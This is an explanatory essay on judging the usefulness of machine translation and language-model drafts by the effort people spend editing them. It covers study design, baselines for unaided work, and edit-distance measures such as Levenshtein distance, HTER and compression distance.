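# Measuring the usefulness of AI outputs by the human effort needed to edit them

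## What editing effort is and why it might show usefulness

A translator is editing a machine translation of a news report for publication. In one sentence, pre-school teachers "could be training to integrate languages" such as French and Polish in "early learn settings". The translator changes *training* to *trained* and *learn* to *learning*, then checks the sentence against the original. The repair takes a few seconds. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) follows this example with a worse one: "it reiterates the instinct of modern language into the primary school curriculum". Swapping a few words won't fix this, so the translator has to go back to the source, work out that the writer meant reinstating modern languages, and rewrite most of the sentence.

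To judge how useful those drafts were, a researcher can ask the translator's opinion or look at how much text the translator changed, how long the editing took and how much attention it needed. Translation researchers have used the second method for over two decades. People now also correct machine drafts of summaries, medical notes and computer code, so the method could be used well beyond translation.

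### Post-editing and why agencies measure it

Post-editing means correcting a machine-produced draft until it is fit for its purpose. The name dates from a time when editors received a translation only after the system had finished the whole text.

How much editing a draft needs depends on its purpose. ISO (2017), the international standards body, distinguishes two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing aims at a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims at a "merely comprehensible" one. As O'Brien points out, an editor following the usual light guidelines would probably leave the sentence about pre-school teachers alone, since any reader can see what it means. Under full guidelines, the same editor makes two corrections. The draft is the same in both cases, so a count of edits means little unless we know which standard the editor followed.

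The idea of post-editing is almost as old as machine translation. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) traces it to a late-1950s plan from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to have editors who knew no Russian turn machine-translated Russian science into good English. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government on automatic language processing, described disappointing results from a project at Georgetown University. After eight years of work, the project tried to produce useful output in 1962 but had to resort to post-editing. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's report, notes that the edited text took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary translation. The report also includes a small experiment, *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, that compared the speed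 and ease of the two methods, a comparison that still matters to translation agencies.

In translation, the main reason to measure editing effort is financial. An agency that buys a machine translation system wants more words per day from the same staff, and it has to measure their output to know whether it gets them. In a 2010 study at the software company Autodesk, which Koponen reviews, twelve professional translators produced on average 74% more words per hour when they corrected the output of a statistical system (one that learns word and phrase correspondences from existing translations) than when they translated unaided. The gain varied considerably among translators. Two other studies from about the same time, with trainees or people new to post-editing, found no significant gain.

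Measuring editing effort also matters for pay. Agencies often price post-editing by the hour or by how closely the draft resembles the finished text, and if the measure understates the effort, the editor isn't paid for the extra work. Koponen therefore treats measuring effort as a matter of working conditions as well as productivity.

### Three kinds of effort

Most researchers use a scheme from Hans Krings, a German translation scholar whose *Repairing Texts* appeared in English in 2001. Krings considered effort "the key issue" in judging whether machine translation is practical (quoted in O'Brien, 2004, *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort*), and he divided it into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the editor spends reading and correcting the draft. Technical effort is the changes to the text, which researchers count as edits or keystrokes, or estimate with a score such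 as HTER, based on the fewest word changes needed to turn the draft into its corrected version. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding errors and planning corrections. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, still organises the research on productivity under these headings.

Krings also argued that time results from the combination of mental and physical work, and that the mental part is decisive because it governs both how much the editor changes and how long the job takes. Two one-word corrections can require very different amounts of mental work. Changing *learn* to *learning* takes a glance, while replacing a technical term that looks plausible but may be wrong can mean rereading the source, searching a glossary and weighing alternatives. Sometimes the editor does all of this, decides that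 the machine's term was right, and leaves the text unchanged.

He found that his editors put more mental effort into sentences of middling quality than into bad ones. This supports the claim, and edit counts alone would not predict it. An editor soon gives up on a bad sentence and rewrites it, but repeatedly compares a half-good one with the original to see which half to trust.

Krings ran his experiments around 1990 with rule-based systems, which translate using hand-written grammars and dictionaries. His participants worked on paper in front of a camera and spoke their thoughts aloud. He found that correcting a draft generally took more mental effort than translating from scratch, as Moorkens recounts in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*. That result has not held up everywhere. The same review describes a 2015 experiment by Carl, Gutermuth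 and Hansen-Schirra in which 24 translators worked from English into German, partly with drafts from Google's system, which was then still statistical. The translators did better on all three kinds of effort when they had a draft, but afterwards they said they preferred translating from scratch. So Krings's division of effort into three kinds has lasted better than his finding about the systems of his day, and the translators' stated preference was a poor guide to how much effort the work had taken.

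Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, raise a more basic objection, that treating total time as thinking time plus typing time is too simplistic. Editors think while they type. Sometimes the thinking leaves the typing unaffected, sometimes it slows it a little, and sometimes it stops it. Subtracting typing time from total time therefore doesn't give thinking time. Krings's claim still holds in that both thinking and typing take time, but it gives no formula for calculating any one of thinking, typing and total time from the other two.

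Mental effort is the most important part of editing effort, but no one can observe it directly. Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, notes that any study of it has to rely on indirect signs. He used eye movements and editors' ratings of their own effort on a nine-point scale. Some of what researchers report as editing effort therefore consists of opinions about how hard the editing was, which have some of the same weaknesses as opinions about the text.

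### Ratings and preferences

Direct assessment and preference judgments are simpler alternatives to measuring editing effort. In direct assessment, a person reads the output and rates it on a continuous scale, commonly from 0 to 100, and the organisers usually average the scores of many raters. In a preference judgment, a person sees two outputs and chooses the better one, which is easier than giving a score.

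Ratings and choices between answers are both standard tools for evaluating and training language models, the systems behind chatbots. To evaluate a model, developers average its ratings over a set of test requests, or let people choose between two models' answers and compute a ranking from the wins and losses. To train one, they collect many choices and fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Developers can also fit a reward model to ratings.

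The usual mathematics for preferences gives each answer a score *s* and assumes that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A set of preferences can therefore show that one draft beats another, but not whether either was worth having. Editing effort has a natural zero, which is a draft the editor accepts unchanged, and a natural comparison, which is the time the job would take with no draft.

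The main argument for looking at effort comes from Lacruz and colleagues, who write that, from an editor's point of view, the quality of a machine translation is highest when correcting it takes the least effort. Ratings come from reflection outside the editing itself and may miss much of what happened during it. An editor who has to put their name to a paragraph has more reason to check its figures than a rater, who can skim it and give it a score of 85. O'Brien likewise considers effort potentially more informative than a count of errors, because it shows how hard the output is to work with.

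That argument holds only if the editor checks the draft, though. An editor in a hurry may miss a serious error and change nothing, which leaves the same record as a perfect draft. A fussy editor may rewrite good sentences to suit their own taste, which makes a sound draft look poor. Raters also miss errors and have their own tastes, so these problems don't show that ratings are better. But they do mean that somebody has to interpret the evidence in a log of edits.

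### Validity and reliability

In measurement theory, a measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to track, and reliable if it gives the same result when the same person or a different one repeats the measurement. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of weight until someone corrects it.

The worry dates back at least to ALPAC (1966), which described a new procedure for scoring translations and complained that earlier methods were too laborious, too arbitrary in their standards, or too lacking in reliability or validity for general use.

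The number of edits can depend on who corrects the text, even though a computer comparing the same two texts will always return the same count. In O'Brien's 2004 experiment, nine professional translators corrected the same German sentence, produced by a rule-based IBM system. The system had rendered "all IBM documentation" as *alle IBM Dokumentation*, and all nine changed the phrase. Four replaced *alle* with *die gesamte* ("the whole"), three made the noun plural, one chose *jegliche* ("any"), and one rebuilt the sentence around a different verb. The translators agreed closely about where the problem was, but their corrections would not all give the same edit count.

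Validity is harder to establish because it requires a criterion, which is an outcome against which to test the measure, such as editing time or judged accuracy. The choice of criterion favors some measures over others. If the criterion is editing time, a count of edits has an advantage because making edits takes time. Similarly, ratings have an advantage if the criterion is how much readers enjoy the text. A claim that one measure is "more valid" than another is therefore incomplete unless it states what the measure is valid for.

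### What "helpful" can mean

People who call a draft helpful may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that it is pleasing to read. Ratings and preferences suit this meaning well because they record the reader's reaction. But pleasing text is not always accurate. Koponen describes a 2009 study by Fiederer and O'Brien, from before neural translation systems, in which evaluators scored sentences that people had either translated themselves or produced by correcting machine drafts. The corrected drafts scored slightly higher on clarity, higher on accuracy and lower on style. When asked to pick their favourite version of each sentence, the evaluators mostly chose the human translation. Someone who had collected only the preferences would have concluded that the corrected drafts were worse and missed that they were more accurate.

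The second meaning is accuracy, which nobody can judge from the draft alone. In a 2015 experiment by Koponen and Salmi, also with pre-neural output, people corrected machine translations without seeing the source text. About 30% of the edited sentences were right in both language and meaning, and another 20% were right in meaning but still had language errors. In roughly half, the editors failed to recover the original meaning, and the amount of effort they put in could not have shown which sentences were accurate. Editing effort is evidence of accuracy only if the editor has access to the facts and consults them.

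A draft may also be helpful in the sense that it takes little work to correct. Editing effort is best suited to measuring this kind of helpfulness because it measures that work directly, or at least the part that can be recorded as keystrokes and time.

The last meaning is that the draft saves work overall, which is usually what an employer or a busy professional cares about. The work saved is the time the task takes without the model, minus the time to read and correct the draft and the expected time lost to errors that remain after editing. Suppose that a letter takes 30 minutes to write unaided and 20 minutes to produce by editing a draft. If one letter in twenty goes out with an error that takes two hours to put right, the expected loss is 6 minutes per letter, so the draft saves 4 minutes. If one letter in ten does, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so using the draft adds 2 minutes of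 work, even though the editing time is still 20 minutes.

Even when no errors remain, quick correction does not guarantee that a draft saves time, because some tasks are quick to do from scratch. O'Brien divided the average time for correcting each sentence by the average time three other translators needed to translate it from scratch, a ratio Krings had proposed. A ratio above 1 means that correcting the draft took longer than translating without it. Of the first 40 sentences, eight had ratios above 1, and most had ratios between 0.6 and 1. Three translators are a small baseline, and the system is long obsolete, but the calculation is still valid. It requires a record of how long the work takes without the machine, which neither ratings nor edit logs contain.

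A single draft can do well on one of these meanings and badly on another. A summary can be fluent but contain a wrong date, and a translation can be faithful but so clumsy that it takes an hour to smooth. We therefore need to ask separately, for each of the four meanings, whether editing effort is better evidence of helpfulness than a rating.

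## Setting up an editing study

An editing study should estimate work saved. As a formula:

work saved = U − E − p × C

U is the unaided time, and E is the time spent reading and correcting the draft. The last term is the expected time lost to leftover errors, where p is the share of finished documents that still contain a serious error from the draft, and C is the time later lost to such an error.

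Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI. Model A's drafts need 12 minutes of editing, and 5% of them keep an error that causes 60 minutes of extra work later. Those errors add an expected 3 minutes per document, so A saves 30 − 12 − 3 = 15 minutes. Model B's drafts need only 7 minutes of editing, but 20% keep such an error, which adds an expected 12 minutes. B therefore saves 30 − 7 − 12 = 11 minutes, which makes it less useful than A even though its drafts need less editing.

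The ranking depends on C, the time lost to an error. B saves more time than A if C is below about 33 minutes. For an internal memo where someone loses 10 minutes to a mistake, A saves 17.5 minutes and B saves 21. C is usually the least certain number in the formula, so it helps to report the result for several values of C.

U is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher, but it does determine whether either is worth using. If the task took 14 minutes unaided, using A would add 1 minute per document and using B would add 5.

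People also make mistakes when they work without a model. According to Koponen's survey, Autodesk's own reviewers marked more of the unaided translations than of the edited ones as needing correction in the company's study of statistical machine translation. If unaided writers in the example left a 60-minute error in 3% of documents, those errors would add an expected 1.8 minutes per document to the time for unaided writing, and A's saving would rise to 16.8 minutes. Whoever checks the edited documents for errors should therefore check the unaided ones too.

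### Drafts that the editor throws away

When an editor gives up on a draft and starts from scratch, the task takes the full unaided time plus the time spent reading the draft. Suppose editors discard one in ten of model A's drafts after 3 minutes. Those tasks take 33 minutes each, which raises the average from 12 minutes to 14.1. Errors in discarded drafts are not passed on, so the expected time lost to errors falls to 2.7 minutes, and model A saves 13.2 minutes per task rather than 15. A researcher who excluded the discarded drafts because nobody had edited them would still report a saving of 15 minutes.

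OpenAI has estimated time and cost for a procedure of this kind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked other experts to compare models' work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. They then calculated what would happen if an expert tried a model once, reviewed the result and did the whole task personally if the result wasn't good enough:

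expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's running time, R is the expert's review time, H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w is the share of comparisons in which the graders rated the model's work better. Across the 220 tasks analysed, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. For OpenAI's GPT-5, w was 39% and M was about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. The same calculation for money makes the work 1.18 times cheaper.

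GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert before review and rework were counted. Counting them removes almost all of that advantage, partly because review alone takes more than a quarter of the time the expert would have needed to do the task. With these averages, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons for an expert to save time by trying it first. The older GPT-4o won 12.5%, and an expert who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed.

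The estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because it assumes that the expert redoes every task the model doesn't win, although much of the losing work was usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share, the expected time would fall to roughly 185 minutes, and it might fall further if they corrected weak work instead of starting over. The estimate could be too low because the formula leaves out bad work that the reviewer misses, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. The win rates also come from 2025 models, so the method is now more useful than the ratios.

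H is also a weak point, because it came from the professionals' own reports of how long their tasks took. Other experts reviewed those reports, but no one timed the same tasks with and without a model.

### The unaided comparison group

People sometimes misjudge how much time a draft saves them. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) timed 18 professional translators working from English into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing drafts from one of two neural systems. Afterwards, four of the 18 rated editing as slower than translating from scratch, even though all of them had been more productive with the drafts. A study that only asked for their impressions would have got the direction of the effect wrong for those four.

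The median gain in words per minute ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch with Google's drafts, and from 10% for Arabic to 95% for Italian with drafts from mBART-50, an openly available system. Unaided speeds also varied a lot. The Turkish translators managed a median of 17.9 words a minute from scratch, and the Ukrainian translators 8.0. With only three translators per language, it is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the language and how much from the translators. Either way, using another group's unaided speed as the baseline could have badly distorted the apparent benefit.

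Company records offer far more data, but they lack a fair comparison group. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words of real jobs from one translation agency, which used a neural system. Editing was on average 66% faster than translating in words per hour, or about 40% less time per word. The results ranged from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish. However, the agency's managers had decided job by job whether to use machine translation, partly based on how well they expected it to perform, so the edited texts may have been easier. Random assignment removes this problem, so even a fairly small randomised study can show whether editing is faster on comparable texts, which these records can't.

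A study also needs to define "unaided". In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues (2019) tested four in-house translators at a Swiss bank. In the comparison condition, the translators kept their usual tools, including a database of earlier translations and a list of specialist terms. Adding neural drafts raised output by 60% for German to French and by 9% for German to Italian, where the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison with a blank page would probably have overstated the benefit of the drafts, since the bank's translators don't normally start from one. For the same reason, a study of model-written letters should let the comparison group use its usual templates.

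The two conditions should otherwise be as alike as possible. In *Translation vs Post-editing of NMT Output*, Stasimioti and Sosoni found that twelve Greek professionals took an average of 7.9 minutes to edit a neural draft and 9.9 minutes to translate a text from scratch, a saving of about 20%. But the texts for editing were longer and harder to read. Per word, the saving is closer to 30%, without adjusting for difficulty. The participants were also told to keep as much of the draft as they could and make no stylistic changes when editing, whereas their translations only had to be publishable. This difference in instructions probably made editing look quicker, and it is unclear how far it offsets the bias from the texts.

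If the budget allows, it is also useful to have people edit a draft that a person wrote, as a further comparison. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) included this condition alongside translation from scratch and drafts from neural systems. If editors change 10% of the words in a good human translation, some of their changes to a machine's draft probably have little to do with its errors.

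### Who edits

The best editor for a study is usually the person who would use the draft. That person knows the facts and would be affected by any mistakes. A hired editor is easier to schedule, but may accept a plausible false claim that the user would have caught.

Users have their own editing habits, though. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. One group was made up of researchers in the field, whom the organisers encouraged to edit their own abstracts. The other was made up of translators, linguists and translation students. Both groups received neural drafts and were told to make the text fit for a French-language journal. On the 24 drafts that both groups edited, the machine's version averaged 175 words, the translators' 177 and the researchers'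 196. An author who adds a clarifying sentence to their own abstract may well improve it, but counting edits treats the addition as a fault in the draft.

Evidence is mixed on whether experienced editors work faster. In the Greek study, professionals who had edited machine translation before took 7.1 minutes per text, while those who hadn't took 10.4. But only two of the twelve professionals were new to the task, and the difference was not statistically significant. Koponen's survey cites a 2014 study by Guerberof Arenas that found no significant difference in speed between experienced and novice editors. It seems safest to recruit people with about as much experience as the eventual users, and to give them practice first. Sarti and colleagues had every translator complete five warm-up documents and excluded those documents from the analysis.

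Even similar people can treat the same draft quite differently. Koponen (2013), in *This translation is not too bad*, gave 11 translation students 139 short English tourist phrases, each with three machine translations into Finnish, one from a rule-based system and two from the online systems of Google and Microsoft, which were then statistical. The students chose the best version of each phrase and, if necessary, corrected it with as few changes as possible.

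One student edited 19 phrases and another edited 46, even though the phrases were simple and the instructions strict. For 78 phrases, all 11 students chose the same translation, so they were judging the same words. They all accepted 44 of these translations unchanged, and they all edited one. For the other 33, some students accepted the translation and others corrected it.

When the students did edit, they changed similar amounts. The median HTER on edited phrases was between 0.17 and 0.20 for ten of the students and 0.23 for the eleventh, or roughly one word in five. Time varied much more, from a median of 5.4 seconds per phrase for the fastest student to 17.0 for the slowest. A study that gave one model's drafts to the fastest student and another model's to the slowest could find a threefold difference in time even if the models were equally good.

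Much of the disagreement was about taste. For "This apple is not too bad", the 11 students produced ten different Finnish sentences. Finnish has two verbs for "want", *tahtoa* and *haluta*, and some students strongly preferred *haluta*. One phrase to translate was a question about whether somebody's daughter wanted to go to the most popular museum. Koponen's slides show that eight students chose a translation with *tahtoa*, and six of them accepted it unchanged. The other three students chose a garbled version that contained *haluta* and repaired it.

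Professionals working on neural drafts vary too. In Terribile's data, the middle half of editing jobs ranged from 530 to 1,440 words per hour, though this reflects differences between jobs as well as between people. One of the four bank translators worked 8% slower with the drafts than without them, and in a group that small, a single unusual editor can determine the result.

### Instructions, quality and sources

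The instruction given to editors can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might write accurate but clumsy letters, while another writes smooth letters with an occasional wrong fact. An editor told to make only the changes needed for accuracy might spend 3 minutes on a clumsy letter and 5 on a smooth one. If told to make the letters good enough to publish, the same editor might need 12 minutes for the clumsy letter and 7 for the smooth one.

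Asking editors for the fewest changes suits a study of errors, because fewer of the counted changes will come from the editor's taste. The researchers who introduced HTER coached their editors to do this. But the Finnish students had the same kind of instruction and still swapped one correct verb for another, so the instruction reduces the problem without removing it. A study can also sort the changes afterwards, as Koponen and Salmi did in *Post-editing quality*, where they judged whether each correction by five student editors was right and whether it was necessary.

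If a study is measuring work saved, the instruction to editors should match the real job. If a company's letters have to be publishable, the study should measure the time editors take to make them publishable, including time spent on style. The people working unaided need the same instruction in the same words.

The study also needs a quality standard and someone to check that both groups meet it, because editors can save time by accepting worse text. Sarti and colleagues asked for publishable translations but did not assess the results, so lower quality could account for some of their gains in speed. At the bank, two translation lecturers scored each text from 1 to 6 without knowing which had involved machine translation. The French texts averaged 4.5 in both conditions, and the Italian texts averaged 4.75 without drafts and 4.88 with them. These scores make the bank's gains in speed more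 convincing, although only four people took part. The translator who was slower with drafts produced above-average work throughout, and Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine translation may help less when someone is aiming for the highest quality.

If a second person normally revises the work, the total should include their time. Revisers at Terribile's agency revised edited translations 38% faster than translations done from scratch, though the agency set the same standard for both. The edited texts may have been better or easier, or the revisers may have taken less care over them. The agency's records can't show which explanation is right, but a separate check of the finished texts could.

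Editors also need the sources they would normally consult. A 2013 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, which Koponen reviews, compared people correcting machine-translated forum posts with and without the original text. For English to German, editors with the original improved accuracy in 56% of sentences, compared with 43% for those without it. For English to French, the original gave no advantage: the figures were 64% with it and 67% without. Forum posts may be easier to guess from context than other documents. For a medical note or a summary of a contract, an editor without the source cannot check most of the facts.

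Taking away reference material can distort the comparison too. The Greek translators could not use dictionaries or the internet, because looking things up could have reduced the eye-tracking data. Stasimioti and Sosoni suspect that this restriction is partly why people deleted and rewrote so much of their own work when translating from scratch. The bank's translators could use any online service except machine translation. A study today should follow the same rule but also exclude chatbots, because the unaided group might otherwise use them.

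### Assigning drafts and hiding their origin

Nobody should work on the same item twice. An editor who has already corrected one draft of a letter knows what the letter should contain, so the second draft will seem easier whichever model wrote it. But giving each model its own editors brings back the problem of fast and slow people. The usual solution is to rotate the conditions:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
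|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | unaided | model A | model B |
| Editor 2 | model A | model B | unaided |
| Editor 3 | model B | unaided | model A |

Each editor works once in each condition, and each document appears once in each. A slow editor or a hard document therefore slows all three conditions. A full study repeats the pattern over many documents and shuffles the order, so tiredness and practice don't always affect the same model. Sarti and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with three translators for each language and a different sequence of conditions for each translator.

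They then fitted a regression to the logarithm of the time spent on each sentence, with terms for the condition, the language and the sentence's length, and a separate baseline for each translator and each sentence. For Ukrainian, the coefficient for Google's drafts was −0.49. Since e^−0.49 is about 0.61, a sentence took about 39% less time with a draft than without one, after allowing for the translator and the sentence's difficulty. For Dutch, the coefficient was lower by a further 0.41, which brings the reduction to about 59%.

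Editors shouldn't know which model wrote a draft, because they may check it more closely if they distrust that model. Sarti and colleagues didn't tell their translators that there were two systems, and Minder and colleagues also kept the system's name from their editors. Removing the name may not be enough to hide which language model wrote a draft. In the GDPval comparisons, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A study can at least strip out names and give every draft the same formatting, then check whether the blinding failed by asking editors at the end to guess which model wrote each draft and seeing if they guess well.

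Editors will always know whether they have a draft, but the people who judge the finished documents can work blind, as the lecturers did for the bank.

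## Computing how much the editor changed

An edit distance is a number that measures how much the editor's corrected version differs from the draft. It depends on what counts as one edit and on whether the researcher divides the number of edits by the length of the text. Do Carmo and Kanojia (2024) use five such measures in *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* to demonstrate the "frailty" of comparing texts statistically.

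### Levenshtein distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It takes its name from Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician who published it in the 1960s. A program finds it by comparing longer and longer openings of the two texts. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first *i* units of the draft and the first *j* units of the corrected version, then

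D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The three options are deleting a unit, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The value of *c* is 0 if the two units match and 1 if they don't. The program starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because removing *i* units takes *i* deletions and adding *j* units takes *j* insertions. The last value it computes is the distance between the two complete texts.

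The units can be characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A translator who changes *training* to *trained* and *learn* to *learning* has made two edits if the units are words and six if they are characters, three for each word. Counting characters therefore gives a draft some credit for a nearly correct word, while counting words treats it the same as an unrelated word.

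A raw distance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how long the texts were. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), people corrected language models' rewordings of arguments from citizen consultations, and the distance between the model's version and the final one was 71 to 81 characters. That could be a light polish of a long paragraph or a complete rewrite of a short sentence. The distance from the citizens' original text to the model's version was larger, at 119 to 135 characters, so people changed the model's wording less than the model had changed the original.

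### TER and HTER

Translation researchers more often use TER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined as

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

A reference translation is one that a person has written for comparison. If there are several, the program counts the edits needed to match the closest one. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or moves a run of words to another place in the sentence. A move counts as one edit however many words it involves and however far they go. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

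Snover and colleagues give the example of a system that wrote "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The system also left out "American" before "New York Times". TER counts four edits: one move, two substitutions and one insertion. Dividing these by the 13 words in the reference gives a score of 0.31. If moves weren't allowed, the minimum would be six edits.

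Finding the true minimum number of edits takes a lot of computation when moves are allowed, so the program approximates it. It repeatedly makes the single move that most reduces the number of remaining edits, until no move helps. Then it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that are left. A different order of moves might occasionally have given a lower total.

The draft in that example is fluent and, apart from the missing "American", correct. TER penalises it for differing from one person's wording. HTER avoids most of this problem by comparing the draft with a corrected version of itself:

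HTER = fewest word edits from the draft to its corrected version ÷ length in words

Snover and colleagues tested both scores on 100 Arabic sentences that two pre-neural systems had translated into English. The average TER was 49.6% against four ordinary reference translations and 33.5% against corrected versions of the systems' output. Substitutions fell the most, probably because the editors accepted many synonyms that the reference translators hadn't used.

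Snover and colleagues coached the editors on which changes TER counts, and the editing software displayed the current minimum as they worked. The editors took three to seven minutes per sentence to produce a good corrected version. Even so, the four editors' average HTER ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%. The researchers warn that without the coaching, scores are much higher and no longer reflect the fewest edits that would have fixed the sentence. An HTER from an ordinary workplace, where nobody is trying to minimise edits, is therefore not comparable with one from this kind of study.

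### Two drafts and their scores

Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give two drafts that HTER ranks very differently from how a reader would. One is "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" The correct version begins "Do not buy", so the draft recommends a product it should warn against. It still gets a good HTER score of 1/9, or 0.11, because the repair is one insertion and the corrected sentence has nine words, not counting punctuation.

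The other draft is "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last." It is ugly but understandable. The corrected version is "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes." Scarton and colleagues count at least five word edits. A full count gives twelve, because eleven of the fourteen words in the corrected version don't appear in the draft and "30 minutes" has to move to the end. The HTER is 12/14, or 0.86.

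This ranking makes sense for an editor, because typing "not" takes a second and rebuilding the battery sentence takes much longer. But the ranking should be reversed for someone who reads the drafts unedited. The score of 0.11 also depends on the editor noticing the missing word.

The battery sentence also shows how much the score depends on details that researchers don't always report, such as the length they divide by. The corrected version has 14 words and the draft has 8. Lacruz and colleagues divided by the length of the draft, which would give 12/8, or 1.5. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the original reference translations, so that "crafty annotators" couldn't lower their scores by writing long corrections.

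The choice of corrected version affects the score even more. An editor who wanted to change as little as possible could have written "Six-hour battery, 30 minutes to full charge." That takes one substitution and one deletion, so the HTER is 2/7, or 0.29. The same draft can therefore have an HTER of 0.29 or 0.86, depending on whether the editor thinks an advertisement needs complete sentences.

### The shortest route and the editor's route

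All these measures compare finished texts and find the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, which may not be the edits the editor made. Lacruz and colleagues describe HTER as the technical effort a draft required, as opposed to the effort the editor made. In their example, an editor starts a change, reconsiders and restores the original wording, so the HTER is 0 even though the editor thought, typed and deleted.

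Do Carmo (2019), in *Edit distances do not describe editing*, compares edit distances with keystroke logs and a word processor's tracked changes. Those two records can show changes that the editor made and later undid or revised, which a comparison of the texts before and after editing can't. Edit distances have the advantage that anyone can compute them years later from two saved files.

Levenshtein distance can also overstate how much work the editor did. Swapping two 300-character paragraphs by cutting one and pasting it below the other takes a few seconds, but the distance may be several hundred characters because it counts moved text as deleted in one place and inserted in another.

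### Compression distance

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, deal with moved and pasted text by borrowing a method from file compression. An algorithm known as LZ77 works through a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier in the text, or a single character if nothing matches. Text that repeats itself gives few phrases. The compression distance from a draft S to a corrected version T is

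d(S → T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S)

where LZ is the number of phrases and S|T is the draft followed by a dividing mark and the corrected version. The distance is roughly the number of pieces that a program needs to assemble the corrected version by copying from what came before.

A draft consisting of the letters ABCDEF has six phrases, because no letter repeats. If the editor moves the second half to the front, the combined text is ABCDEF|DEFABC. Its nine phrases are the six letters, the mark, DEF and ABC, so the distance is 3. An unedited copy would have a distance of 2, for the mark and one long phrase. The move therefore adds 1, and it would add about the same if each half were a page long. The Levenshtein distance is 6 for the six letters and would be in the thousands for two pages.

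The distance handles deletions poorly. If the editor keeps ABC and deletes the rest, the phrases are the six letters, the mark and ABC, so the distance is 2, the same as for no editing. A low score is defensible because cutting the end off a draft is quick, but the editor still had to read the text before deciding to cut it. A model that pads every answer with two useless paragraphs should not get the same score as one that doesn't.

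Devatine and Abraham tested the measure on 200 accounting questions in French. A company already had an expert answer to each question on file, but Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from early 2024, answered the questions without seeing them. Four accountants, who could see the expert answers, then each corrected and improved all 200 of the model's answers, producing 800 edited texts. The time recorded for each text ran from when the accountant received the draft to when they submitted the correction.

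The table gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with editing time. A value of 1 would mean that time rises in a perfect straight line with distance, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Draft only | Draft plus expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

For the right-hand column, Devatine and Abraham attached the expert answer to the draft before computing each distance. This suits compression distance, because a sentence that an accountant pasted from the expert answer then counts as one copied phrase. It makes little sense for the other two measures, because they count the attached answer as part of the draft, and every sentence of it that the accountant didn't use adds deletions that nobody made. A fairer comparison is between compression distance with the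 expert answer attached, at 0.81, and Levenshtein distance without it, at 0.68. Without the expert answer, compression distance leads by only 0.03.

Compression distance's advantage seems to come mainly from recognising pasted text. The advantage disappeared when Devatine and Abraham reran the measures on translations collected by Scarton and colleagues. Five professional translators had corrected English–Spanish drafts from systems of 2008 to 2012, using software that did not directly support moving blocks of text. Compression and Levenshtein distance both had correlations with editing time between 0.55 and 0.73, depending on the translator.

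Even a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in the accountants' times unexplained by the distance, since 0.81 squared is 0.66. Some of that variation presumably comes from time they spent reading sentences that needed no changes.

### The effect of length

TER predicted editing time poorly in both tests, with correlations of 0.42 for the accountants and between 0.26 and 0.38 for the five translators. This form of TER, which compares a draft with its own corrected version, is usually called HTER. But when Scarton and colleagues compared HTER with the same translators' seconds per word, they found correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

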